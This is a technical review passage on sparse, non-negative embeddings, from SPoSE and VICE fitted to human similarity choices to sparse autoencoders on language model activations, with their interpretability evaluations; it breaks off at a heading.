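The word embeddings in the previous section were learned from text, and people judged them only afterwards. Psychologists have also applied sparsity and non-negativity to human judgements themselves. In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk three photographs at a time and asked which object was least like the other two. This amounts to choosing the most similar pair. The photographs had no captions and covered 1,854 kinds of object from the THINGS database.

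The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. If a tomato appears with lipstick and a rock, people might pair it with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because they could throw either one. Comparing each object with many others should therefore reveal many of its properties, including ones people would not think to list.

### From choices to vectors

Zheng and colleagues called their method *sparse positive similarity embedding* (SPoSE). Each object i has a vector xᵢ with no negative entries, and the similarity of two objects is the dot product of their vectors, Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ. For a triplet of objects i, j and k, the probability that a person pairs i with j is

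p(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ))

This formula is a *softmax*, which turns the three similarities into three probabilities that add up to 1. Training minimises

−Σ log p(chosen pair) + λ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖₁

where the first sum runs over all triplets and the second is the usual L1 penalty.

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Object | Food | Red | Throwable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
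| Lipstick | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Rock | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Milk | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

For tomato, lipstick and rock, the similarities are 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 for tomato and lipstick, 0.5 for tomato and rock, and 0 for lipstick and rock. Their exponentials are 6.05, 1.65 and 1, so the model gives the three pairs probabilities of 70, 19 and 11 percent. If a worker picks the rock as the odd one out, the triplet adds −log 0.70, or 0.36, to the loss. If the worker picks the lipstick, the triplet adds 1.66. Replacing the rock with milk brings in the food dimension. Tomato and milk have a similarity of 3.0, and the model gives that pair a probability of 74 percent.

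Because the vectors are non-negative, only shared properties make objects similar. If negative values were allowed, a hammer and a banana could both have −1 on an animal dimension, which would add 1 to their similarity just because neither is an animal.

The predictions depend only on dot products, so rotating the axes doesn't change them, as with word counts. SPoSE relies on sparsity and non-negativity to fix the axes. Zheng and colleagues show one way the L1 penalty helps. Suppose two dimensions are nearly identical, and an object has a value of 1 on both. Merging them into one dimension with a value of 1.41 preserves the similarities, since 1.41² ≈ 1² + 1², but lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.41. A penalty on squared values would be 2 in both cases. SPoSE can therefore start with more dimensions than it needs and shrink the redundant ones towards zero, although it may also merge two real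 properties that nearly always occur together.

### How well the vectors predict choices

Zheng and colleagues collected 1.45 million usable judgements, about 0.14 percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. They started with 90 dimensions and kept 49. The median object had 14 non-zero entries.

People often disagree about triplets, so no model can predict every choice. To estimate the best possible accuracy, or *noise ceiling*, the researchers collected up to 25 answers to each of several hundred new triplets. A model that always predicted the most popular answer would have been right 67.3 percent of the time. SPoSE was right 63.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for random guessing, so it achieved about 89 percent of the possible improvement over chance.

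In a harder test, they chose 48 objects from different categories and retrained the model without any triplet that contained two of them. The retrained model's predicted similarities for pairs of these objects correlated at 0.90 with the similarities implied by people's choices.

Vectors learned from text did much worse. The best dense vectors tested predicted 49.3 percent of choices, and 2,500-dimensional NNSE vectors predicted 49.1 percent, although the NNSE vocabulary covered only 129 of the test triplets. Neither set was trained on the judgements. The source of the data evidently mattered far more for prediction than whether the vectors were sparse and non-negative.

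### Naming the dimensions and rating objects on them

Hebart, Zheng and colleagues tested the 49 dimensions on people in 2020. According to *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022), the participants could label the dimensions coherently. Some represented categories such as animals and food, and others represented functions, materials or visual properties such as a coarse pattern.

A second test, described in *How the mind sees the world* (Riesenhuber, 2020), a commentary on the study, is more convincing. Participants saw each dimension only through example images and then rated objects on it. Their ratings predicted people's similarity judgements for pairs of objects. These predictions should have failed if the participants had misunderstood the dimensions. As in the word intrusion test, participants could be wrong, but they also had to do more than recognise what the top few items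 have in common. However, the test covered only dimensions from the constrained model, so it can't show how much the constraints contributed.

Property lists provide some independent evidence. Zheng and colleagues used a database of 5,929 properties that other people had listed for several hundred objects. They predicted each SPoSE dimension from a non-negative weighted sum of these properties, and the median correlation between the predicted and actual dimensions was 0.58. The properties that best predicted four example dimensions included being an animal, being made of metal, being made of wood and being red.

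### VICE and stability across runs

SPoSE can reach different solutions from different random starts. Zheng and colleagues ran it 11 more times and got between 47 and 50 dimensions. On average, about 39 of them had a correlation of at least 0.8 with a dimension in another run.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tried to improve on SPoSE with *Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings* (VICE). The values on the two most important SPoSE dimensions had a spike at zero and a wide spread of larger values, rather than the exponential distribution that an L1 penalty assumes. VICE therefore assumes a mixture of two bell curves centred on zero, a narrow one for properties that barely apply to an object and a wide one for those that do. This *spike-and-slab prior* pushes small values towards zero while shrinking large ones less.

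VICE also learns a mean and a standard deviation for each entry to represent uncertainty. It keeps a dimension only if more than five objects have at least a 95 percent probability of a value above zero on that dimension. SPoSE instead uses a cut-off that the researcher chooses.

Muttenthaler and colleagues ran both methods from 20 random starts on three sets of judgements. The last two columns of the table give the share of dimensions whose correlation with their best matches in the other runs averaged above 0.8.

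| Items | Dimensions, VICE | Dimensions, SPoSE | Reproducible, VICE | Reproducible, SPoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,854 objects | 44 | 52 | 87% | 81% |
| 2,372 adjectives | 21 | 22 | 77% | 72% |
| 36 foods | 5 | 16 | 87% | 63% |

The differences in reproducibility were statistically significant for objects and foods but not for adjectives. On the full set of objects, the two methods predicted choices equally well (63.8 and 63.7 percent). VICE's advantage was larger with less data. When trained on 5 percent of the judgements, SPoSE did only slightly better than guessing, while VICE did much better. Muttenthaler and colleagues consider the dimensions of both methods equally interpretable because the constraints are similar, but they support this with examples rather than a new test on people.

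SPoSE's dimensions are stable across random starts, but their number grew with the data set, so it may not be a fact about the mind. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues later enlarged the data set to about 4.7 million judgements. SPoSE then found 66 dimensions instead of 49, although accuracy had already levelled off with the smaller data set. They estimated that the number would stop growing at about 67.5.

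### Fitting judgements without one or both constraints

People made these choices and presumably noticed things like color, material and use, so we should expect the data to reflect some nameable properties. Readable dimensions are therefore less surprising here than in text statistics or network activations. But the fact that people notice these properties doesn't explain why single dimensions match single properties. As with word embeddings, none of the studies here had the same raters judge dimensions fitted with and without each constraint, though some fitted models to human judgements with fewer constraints.

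Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) dropped the sparsity penalty in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*. They turned the 4.7 million choices into a table S of pairwise similarities, based on how often people kept two objects together when both were in a triplet. Each pair had appeared about eight times on average. They then looked for a non-negative table W, with one row per object, that minimises the squared error between S and WWᵀ. This is a form of non-negative matrix factorisation in which W is both the dictionary and the code.

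The number of dimensions was chosen by hiding some of the similarities and checking how well each version predicted them. The best version had 35 dimensions, about half of SPoSE's 66. It predicted 63.97 percent of held-out choices, compared with 64.12 percent for SPoSE and a ceiling of 67.67 percent. Accuracy close to SPoSE's is therefore possible with fewer dimensions and no L1 penalty.

The experiment is less informative about how interpretable the dimensions are. Mahner, Lam and colleagues found them highly interpretable across data sets from people, brains and networks, but they relied on their own inspection of the top items. They also note that non-negativity tends to produce sparse dimensions, so dropping the penalty does not remove sparsity. They warn that surplus dimensions can look coherent even when they only fit noise. Some of the 66 SPoSE dimensions might only fit noise, or the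 35 dimensions might merge properties that SPoSE separates.

Other researchers have fitted human similarity judgements without requiring sparsity or non-negativity. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) places a different, smaller set of words in a three-dimensional space so that distances predict people's choices. The embedding predicted 75 percent of held-out choices, which matched the average agreement between people. For the THINGS objects, *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes a linear map from a vision network's features to vectors that can have negative entries and whose dot products predict the human choices. Rotating either embedding leaves its predictions unchanged, so there is no reason to expect its axes to have names. Neither project tried to name the axes, so the results show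 only that prediction does not require the constraints.

### Choices made by networks

Researchers have also run the experiment with neural networks in place of people. Fitting the human and network choices in the same way lets researchers compare the dimensions one by one, which a single overall similarity score does not allow.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) studied VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs. For each triplet of images, they chose the pair whose activations in the network's second-to-last layer had the largest dot product. They fitted VICE to 20 million of these simulated choices and got 70 dimensions. Fitting it to the 4.7 million human choices gave 68.

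The pairwise similarities in the two embeddings correlated at 0.55. The best-matched pairs of dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, but the correlations declined gradually across the remaining pairs. Two raters from the laboratory, who did not know which dimensions came from the network, found the network's dimensions less interpretable overall. They also judged more of the network's dimensions to be visual, or a mixture of visual and semantic, whereas semantic dimensions dominated the human embedding.

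Some of the network's dimensions resembled human ones but responded to partly different things. One seemed to stand for animals, and the images with the highest values fitted that label. But the network gave low values to some animals that scored high on the matching human dimension, and high values to cages and mesh. The researchers had also generated images to maximise individual dimensions, and these seemed to confirm the labels. They found the mismatch only when they looked for images on which the human and network dimensions disagreed.

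In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected about 4.7 million similarity judgements from each of two early chatbot models. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 written descriptions of the objects and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the photographs. They then fitted SPoSE to each model's judgements and chose to keep 66 dimensions for both so that the number would match the human embedding.

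| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices predicted | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Share of the distance from chance to ceiling | 74% | 74% | 91% |
| Dimensions judged easy to interpret | 60 of 66 | 57 of 66 | 62 of 66 |
| Dimensions correlated above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |

Du and colleagues report higher shares of the ceiling, 87 and 86 percent for the models, because they do not subtract the third of choices that guessing would get right. After that correction, the dimensions explain the models' choices noticeably less well than they explain human choices.

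A correlation of 0.4 is also a lenient threshold for a match, since it leaves 84 percent of the variance unexplained. The mismatches follow a pattern. ChatGPT-3.5 had no dimensions for color or shape, and both models had categories, such as vegetables and headwear, that were narrower than people's.

As a control, Du and colleagues applied the method to random representations and found none of the resulting dimensions interpretable, so the constraints do not produce interpretable dimensions from just any data. But the models' choices are not independent of human concepts, because people had named and photographed the objects in all these studies, and the models had learned from human text or labels.

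These dimensions describe a model's answers, which may not reflect its activations. Du and colleagues compared answers and activations in open models by computing similarities between objects from each model's choices and from the cosines between its internal vectors. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.55 for the language model Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which also processes images.

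## Sparse autoencoders: the same constraints applied to network activations

Researchers can apply sparsity and non-negativity directly to a model's activations instead of collecting its answers, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE's code typically has many times more entries than the activation vector it describes because of superposition.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and the network uses them to store three features. It can give the features the directions

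w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. When feature 1 is active at strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0). A later layer can read the features back by taking the dot product of this vector with each direction, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are *interference* from feature 1. A ReLU removes them and leaves the correct answer, (1, 0, 0).

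With features 1 and 2 both active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each active feature appears at half its strength. With all three active, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none is active.

The arrangement therefore suits features that are rarely active together. If three features are each independently active for 5 percent of inputs, about 5 percent of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. That share rises to 57 percent if each feature is active for half the inputs.

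In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it with a ReLU. When five features of differing importance had to share two dimensions and were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80 percent of inputs, the network stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions, because they could not remove the interference between features.

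Elhage and colleagues also measured the share of a dimension that each feature gets. A feature gets 2/3 of a dimension in a triangle, 1/2 in an opposite pair and 2/5 in a pentagon. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at fractions like these. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) later derived this kind of geometry mathematically, on the assumption that a network uses all its capacity. Real features differ in importance and frequency, though, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

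Under superposition, rotating the axes is not enough to separate the features, because each axis of a two-dimensional code mixes at least two of the three features whichever way it points. A dictionary with three directions can give each feature its own direction, but then many codes reconstruct the same activation exactly. In the triangle, the three directions sum to zero, so adding the same number to every entry of the code leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

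When features 1 and 2 are active, both (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) rebuild the activation perfectly. The second code has the lower L0 and the lower L1, so a sparsity penalty alone would select it, even though feature 3 is absent. Non-negativity rules that code out. This only helps because the features in the example are never negative, which Elhage and colleagues also assumed when they generated their data. If feature 3 could be −1, we could not tell from the activation which code was correct.

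### From activation to code and back

To train an SAE, researchers run a network on a large body of text and record the activation vector at one place in the network, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. They get one vector for each *token*, the word or piece of a word that a language model processes as a unit. The SAE then learns to rebuild these vectors.

Here is one pass through an SAE with three latents. Its dictionary D consists of the three triangle directions. For simplicity, the rows of its encoder matrix W are the same directions, each encoder bias is −0.1 and the decoder offset b is zero. The activation is x = (0.9, 0.2), which could be feature 1 plus some noise.

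1. The *encoder* computes Wx + bₑ, where bₑ is the list of encoder biases. The dot products are 0.90, −0.28 and −0.62, and adding the biases gives 0.80, −0.38 and −0.72.
2. The *activation function*, here a ReLU, sets the negative numbers to zero. The code z is (0.80, 0, 0).
3. The *decoder* computes Dz + b, which is 0.80 × (1, 0) = (0.80, 0).
4. The *loss* is ‖x − (Dz + b)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The squared error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. With λ = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.08, for a total of 0.13.

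Training repeats this for many activations and adjusts W, bₑ, D and b in small steps to lower the average loss. The encoder matrix and the dictionary usually diverge during training. The loss does not measure what a latent means, so people label latents afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate them.

A common failure is the *dead latent*, which never or almost never activates. If a latent's ReLU outputs zero for every input, the latent receives no gradient to revive it. According to Barez and colleagues, dead latents can make up 10 to 50 percent of the dictionary in a badly tuned SAE. One remedy is to reinitialize them periodically, using inputs that the SAE reconstructs poorly.

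### The encoder as one step of sparse coding

Classical sparse coding has no encoder. With the dictionary held fixed, it searches for the best code for each input, usually over many steps. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show that the common SAE encoders have the form of a single step of such a search. The quantity to minimise is

½‖x − (Dz + b)‖² + λR(z)

where R is a penalty on the code. The *proximal gradient method* repeats two moves. The first changes the code in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error fastest, which gives a provisional code u. The second replaces u with the code z that minimises ½‖z − u‖² + λR(z), so that z stays close to u but has a low penalty.

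If the search starts from a code of zeros and takes a step of size 1, the first move gives u = Dᵀ(x − b). A single step with these values is only a rough approximation, so Zhu and colleagues replace Dᵀ with a learned matrix W and −Dᵀb with a learned bias bₑ. The first move becomes Wx + bₑ, which is the SAE's encoder. The second move becomes the activation function, whose form depends on R.

In all three cases, R includes a term that is zero if every entry of the code is non-negative and infinite otherwise, while the rest of R differs from case to case.

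- If it is L1, the second move subtracts λ from every entry and sets negative results to zero. This is a ReLU shifted by λ.
- If it is L0, keeping an entry costs λ and dropping it costs ½u². The second move therefore keeps an entry unchanged if it is above √(2λ), and otherwise sets it to zero. This function is called JumpReLU.
- If it allows at most k non-zero entries, the second move keeps the k largest. This is TopK.

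The table shows each rule's output for u = (1.0, 0.7, 0.2, −0.9), with λ = 0.3 and k = 2. The last column leaves out the non-negativity term.

| Penalty | Activation function | Non-negative code | Signed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Shifted ReLU | (0.7, 0.4, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0.4, 0, −0.6) |
| L0 | JumpReLU | (1.0, 0, 0, 0) | (1.0, 0, 0, −0.9) |
| At most two non-zero entries | TopK | (1.0, 0.7, 0, 0) | (1.0, 0, 0, −0.9) |

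The first row also shows shrinkage, which the other two avoid. Zhu and colleagues argue that JumpReLU and TopK perform better than ReLU for another reason, which is that an ordinary ReLU corresponds to a λ close to zero, and so to weak pressure towards sparsity. This is doubtful, and shrinkage is the more likely explanation, because the encoder learns its biases, and lowering a bias by 0.3 has exactly the same effect as shifting the ReLU by 0.3.

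As the last column shows, the method works just as well without non-negativity, and Zhu and colleagues build an SAE called AbsTopK from the signed version of TopK. Dorrell describes non-negative codes as "a common but non-essential choice", reflecting the idea that components should contribute in one direction only. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) go further in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* and assume that the true features themselves are never negative. If that assumption is false, constraining the code can still be useful, but a proof that relies on the assumption no longer applies.

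A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent. Because a small change in a threshold usually leaves the output unchanged, training has to use an approximate gradient. TopK avoids this approximation, but it uses the same number of latents for every input, whether a comma or the end of a complicated sentence. The Batch TopK variant keeps the Bk largest entries across a batch of B inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule so that the code for one input does not depend on the other inputs in the batch.

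### What SAEs share with NNSE and SPINE

Researchers had already done most of this for word embeddings. The table compares NNSE and SPINE with a fairly typical SAE from *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024). That SAE was trained on GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

| | NNSE | SPINE | SAE on GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|
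| Code | Non-negative | Non-negative, at most 1 | Non-negative |
| Dictionary | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Sparsity | L1 penalty | Average and partial sparsity losses | L1 penalty |
| Source of the vectors | Context scores | GloVe or word2vec | Activations at layer 9 |
| One vector for each | Word | Word | Token in its context |
| Training examples | About 40,000 | 15,000 | 406 million |
| Entries in the code | 1,000 | 1,000 | 16,896 |
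| Active entries | About 51 | Target of up to 150 | About 36 |
| How the code is found | Optimisation for each word | One-layer encoder | One-layer encoder |

SPINE is already a sparse autoencoder in the modern sense, apart from its cap on activations at 1 and its particular losses. The SAE on GPT-2 Small shares NNSE's objective but finds its codes with an encoder instead of an optimiser. Running an optimiser is manageable for 40,000 words but takes a lot of compute for hundreds of millions of tokens, whereas the encoder needs only one matrix multiplication.

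The change from words to tokens matters more for what a code can represent. SPINE gives "remote" a single code, which has to cover both the "distant" and "remote control" senses. An SAE produces a new code for each occurrence, so "bank" can activate one latent in a text about rivers and another in a text about loans.

The GPT-2 code is also far sparser relative to its width. This SAE uses about 0.2 percent of its latents for a token, while NNSE uses about 5 percent of its dimensions for a word. The SAE's code is 22 times as wide as the 768-number activation, compared with a little over three times the input width for SPINE.

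SAEs also differ from NNSE and SPINE in that their input vectors are network activations. An activation is one stage of a computation, so a researcher can alter a latent and see whether the model's output changes. NNSE and SPINE scored highly in tests with human judges, but those results may not carry over to activations, so SAEs need to be tested separately.

### From word senses to very large dictionaries

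Word embeddings had also been described as sums of hidden vectors. In 2018, Arora and colleagues argued that the vector of a word with several meanings is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the separate meanings, and they used sparse coding to recover these from GloVe. Klindt and colleagues note that Arora's group evaluated the result with a "police lineup" test, which involves picking out a word's true senses from a list that also contains senses of other words.

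In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied a similar method to the activations of BERT, an earlier language model. They factorised the activations from all layers together, with a non-negative code and a signed dictionary. Klindt and colleagues point out that some of the resulting dimensions responded to repeated patterns in the text.

SAEs for language models became popular in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explicitly linked them to superposition. Superposition is useful only if features are rarely active, so we should be able to recover the features by finding directions that reconstruct each activation when a few of them are combined. This is the sparse coding problem that Olshausen and Field had posed for images. Also in autumn 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*.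 They split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's summary of the paper.

The next year, researchers applied SAEs to much larger models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations. Other groups published SAEs for open models, so researchers without the computing power to train their own could use them. Examples include the Gemma Scope SAEs, which use JumpReLU, and the Llama Scope SAEs, which use TopK.

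According to Barez and colleagues, the L1 version had become mainly a baseline by late 2026. They warn that newer methods may beat it partly because it shrinks its activation values, however good its dictionary is. For models with more than 10 billion parameters, the main open collections of sparse autoencoders are Gemma Scope and its successor, Gemma Scope 2, which both use JumpReLU. No variant is best on every measure, and a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity does not reliably lead to better results on other tasks. Most of the evidence comes from two model families, Llama and Gemma.

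Researchers have also changed what the code reconstructs. A *transcoder* takes the input of one network component and predicts that component's output, so its latents describe a step of the computation instead of a single vector. A *crosscoder* reconstructs the activations of several layers, or of several models, from one shared code. Tang and colleagues treat SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders as versions of the same problem with different inputs and targets.

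SAEs now have such varied uses that some have opposite aims. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies. One of them used SAE latents to remove information about a text's language, so that a search could match documents across languages. Another strengthened the same kind of information to control the language of a model's replies.

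### Factorising activations without an encoder

Some methods resemble NNSE more closely than the SAE does. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) factorises the activations of models that process both images and text. For a new input, it holds the dictionary fixed and finds the non-negative code that minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty. NNSE would code a word the same way, using context scores instead of activations.

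Shafran and colleagues also factorise a table of activations directly, but they impose sparsity on the dictionary directions instead of the code. Their table holds neuron activations from a language model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, with one column per token. Semi-NMF splits this table into a signed dictionary and a non-negative code. After updating each direction, they keep only the small percentage of its entries with the largest absolute values. Each direction therefore involves a limited group of neurons, but nothing directly limits how many directions a token can use. Without an extra rule such as this truncation, semi-NMF does not single out one dictionary.

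The dictionaries have only 100 to 400 directions, far fewer than the number of neurons, so they can't list every feature that a layer stores in superposition. In exchange, the table of codes records directly how much each token in the data contributed to each direction.

To test the directions, Shafran and colleagues had a language model describe each one from its strongest inputs, then write five sentences that expressed the description and five neutral ones. More than three quarters of the directions matched the sentences expressing their description better than the neutral ones. The directions did better than SAEs of the same size trained on the same data, and about as well as much larger public SAEs. The comparison with the public SAEs is less controlled because their descriptions came from other people's software. Barez and colleagues note that few studies have systematically compared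 the two approaches at large scale.

### What a single pass misses

An SAE's encoder is fast because it doesn't search for the best code. The difference between its code and the best one is called the *amortisation gap* because the work of training one encoder is spread over all later inputs.

The gap exists because the encoder computes each entry without regard to the others, while full sparse coding can adjust them together. In the triangle, when features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the encoder from the worked example outputs (0.4, 0.4, 0), with a squared error of 0.36. Full sparse coding with the same dictionary and λ gives (0.9, 0.9, 0), with an error of 0.01.

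More training would not fully fix this. For a perfect code, latent 1 must stay at 1 when feature 2 or feature 3 joins feature 1, so its encoder weights must be at right angles to both w₂ and w₃. In two dimensions, only the zero vector meets both conditions, and a latent with zero weights has the same value for every input. O'Neill and colleagues prove more generally that no encoder of this form can recover every code, even where an exact search could, if any combination of up to K features can occur, with K at least 2, and the activation has fewer dimensions than there are features.

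The theorem does not give the size of the gap. If the dictionary directions are all at right angles, there is no gap, because one step of the search reaches the best code. Large models are closer to this case than the triangle is. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. If 35 other latents are active at strength 1, they typically change a simple dot-product reading by about 0.2, which is less than in the triangle but not negligible. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to find the best code for every activation.

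O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three features active at a time. Codes from full sparse coding correlated with the true codes over 10 percent better than codes from an SAE. Part of this difference may come from the SAE's activation function. The true strengths followed a bell curve centered on zero, so about half of them were negative. The encoder could not have produced those values if it ended in a ReLU, as it did in the GPT-2 experiment.

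O'Neill and colleagues compared three ways of computing the code on GPT-2 Small: the ordinary encoder, an encoder with an extra hidden layer, and a search of 100 steps per batch. They scored 500 latents from each by having one language model explain a latent and another use the explanation to predict when the latent would activate. The median score was about 0.6 for the ordinary encoder and 0.83 for the one with the extra layer. The search, in principle the closest to true sparse coding, also scored about 0.6, and its reconstruction was the worst of the three. They suspect the search was poorly tuned, and they say the extra layer's success still needs explaining. Better encoders may well make latents more readable, but this experiment doesn't show that a smaller gap is the reason.

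One argument for a simple encoder is that a powerful one might extract features the network never uses, since the later layers read the activations with fairly simple operations. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this argument to Bricken and colleagues but find limiting the encoder in this way too restrictive, because the activations are the product of many rounds of computation. One compromise is to keep the dictionary from a trained SAE and replace only its encoder with a search. In the artificial data, search gave the most accurate codes when the true dictionary was known.

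An accurate code still depends on a good dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore separate encoding errors from gaps in the training data, since an SAE may lack a latent for a concept just because the concept was rare in its training text. They cite an artificial test of a method that sets target frequencies for its latents. The method recovered all 128 features when the targets covered the features' actual frequencies, but only 3.9 percent of them when the targets did not.

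## Can people tell what a sparse autoencoder's units respond to?

Most human tests of word embeddings showed people a short list of words. This doesn't work as well for SAEs, because a latent's response to a word depends on the context. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) therefore adapted the word intrusion test to use snippets of text.

Each puzzle contains five snippets of 32 tokens. Four of them activate the latent, and highlights show where it fires. The fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one, and it has about as many highlights, placed on random tokens. Someone who guesses will be right 1 time in 5.

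The four activating snippets in a puzzle come from the same decile (tenth) of the latent's activations, ranked by strength. A latent's score is its average over the deciles, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. The tests of word embeddings, by contrast, used only the top few words.

Paulo and Belrose trained four TopK SAEs, with 32 active latents per token, on different layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model. They did the puzzles themselves, around 10 to 20 for each of 56 latents. They found the intruder 65 percent of the time overall, and 78 percent of the time when the snippets came from the highest deciles. If they guessed whenever they saw no pattern, they saw a pattern in about 56 percent of the puzzles. A third of the latents scored above 80 percent, while one in seven scored below 30 percent, which is close to chance.

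These percentages aren't comparable with the 75 percent for SPINE or the 92 percent for NNSE. Weak activations make the snippet test harder, but the highlights make it easier, because the answer is obvious when four snippets have the same highlighted word. The highlights might also help regardless of meaning, because latents sometimes fire on several adjacent tokens and random highlights are seldom adjacent.

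Paulo and Belrose were also the judges. They did not know the answers or the deciles, but they know better than most people what SAE latents tend to look like, which may have helped them. With 10 to 20 puzzles per latent, a typical latent's score has a standard error of 11 to 15 percentage points. Most importantly, they tested only SAE latents. Without neurons or a signed code in the same test, we can't tell from the 65 percent how much sparsity and non-negativity contributed.

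The judgements were fairly consistent. On a smaller set of 40 latents, two human judges' scores correlated at 0.87, although each judge saw only three to five puzzles per latent. Paulo and Belrose also gave the puzzles for the 56 latents to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, and its ranking of the latents correlated at 0.85 with the human ranking. People usually scored higher than the model, which suggests the model was not relying on patterns too complicated for people to see. A weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, found only 27 percent of the intruders.

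### Scoring a written explanation

Nobody can judge millions of latents by hand, so most researchers use *automated interpretability*, in which language models write and test a description of each latent. The procedure has three steps.

1. The researcher runs the original model on a large body of text and collects snippets that activate the latent.
2. A language model reads the snippets and writes a short explanation, such as "words about deadlines".
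3. A language model that sees only the explanation and some other snippets predicts where the latent is active. The latent's score depends on how well the predictions match the real activations.

The third step has several versions. In *simulation*, the model predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token. In *detection*, it predicts whether the latent activates anywhere in a snippet. In *fuzzing*, it judges whether the marked tokens in a snippet fit the explanation.

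A low score can mean that the latent is incoherent or that the explanation was bad. Paulo and Belrose add that people may recognise a pattern without being able to describe it. In their sample, human intruder scores correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores, but at 0.84 with the scores of a language model that solved the intruder puzzles directly.

Scores also depend on how the evaluation is done. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that the choice of text, sampling method, explaining model and wording together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. Fuzzing was unreliable under all the conditions tested. Small differences between the published scores of two SAEs may therefore come from the evaluation rather than the latents.

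Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a different problem: the test items themselves can reveal the answers. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE latents with their examples and scores, stores fuzzing tests with 20 activating snippets and 5 non-activating ones. In an activating snippet, the software marks only tokens with at least 30 percent of the snippet's peak activation. In a non-activating snippet, it marks as many random tokens as there are active tokens in a typical activating snippet, including weakly active ones. Non-activating snippets therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

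For one latent, every activating snippet had one mark and every non-activating snippet had two, so counting marks gives a perfect score without reading the explanation or the text. Over 500 latents from GPT-2 Small, a rule given the number of marks in the non-activating snippets reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, where 0.5 is chance. The language models that had read the explanations reached 0.838. On 500 new latents, a rule that estimated the number from the unlabelled snippets scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models.

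Simulation has a similar weakness on Neuronpedia's snippets. They are 17 tokens long, and 91 percent of the activating ones peak on the middle token. Always predicting activity only on the middle token gave an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations.

The language models did not necessarily use a shortcut. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items with matching marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 24 points less likely to accept an activating snippet if its middle token was unmarked. It may have used the shortcut, or those snippets may have been harder.

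Chen also tested simulation on snippets cut at random positions. One model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.33 when it read the right explanation and at 0.01 when it read another latent's. Explanations can therefore carry information, but a score of 0.84 means little until we know what a rule that ignores the explanation would score. Chen did not show that any published ranking of latents was wrong, but the test for this was weak because it also missed a shortcut that Chen had planted.

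### Five medical experts

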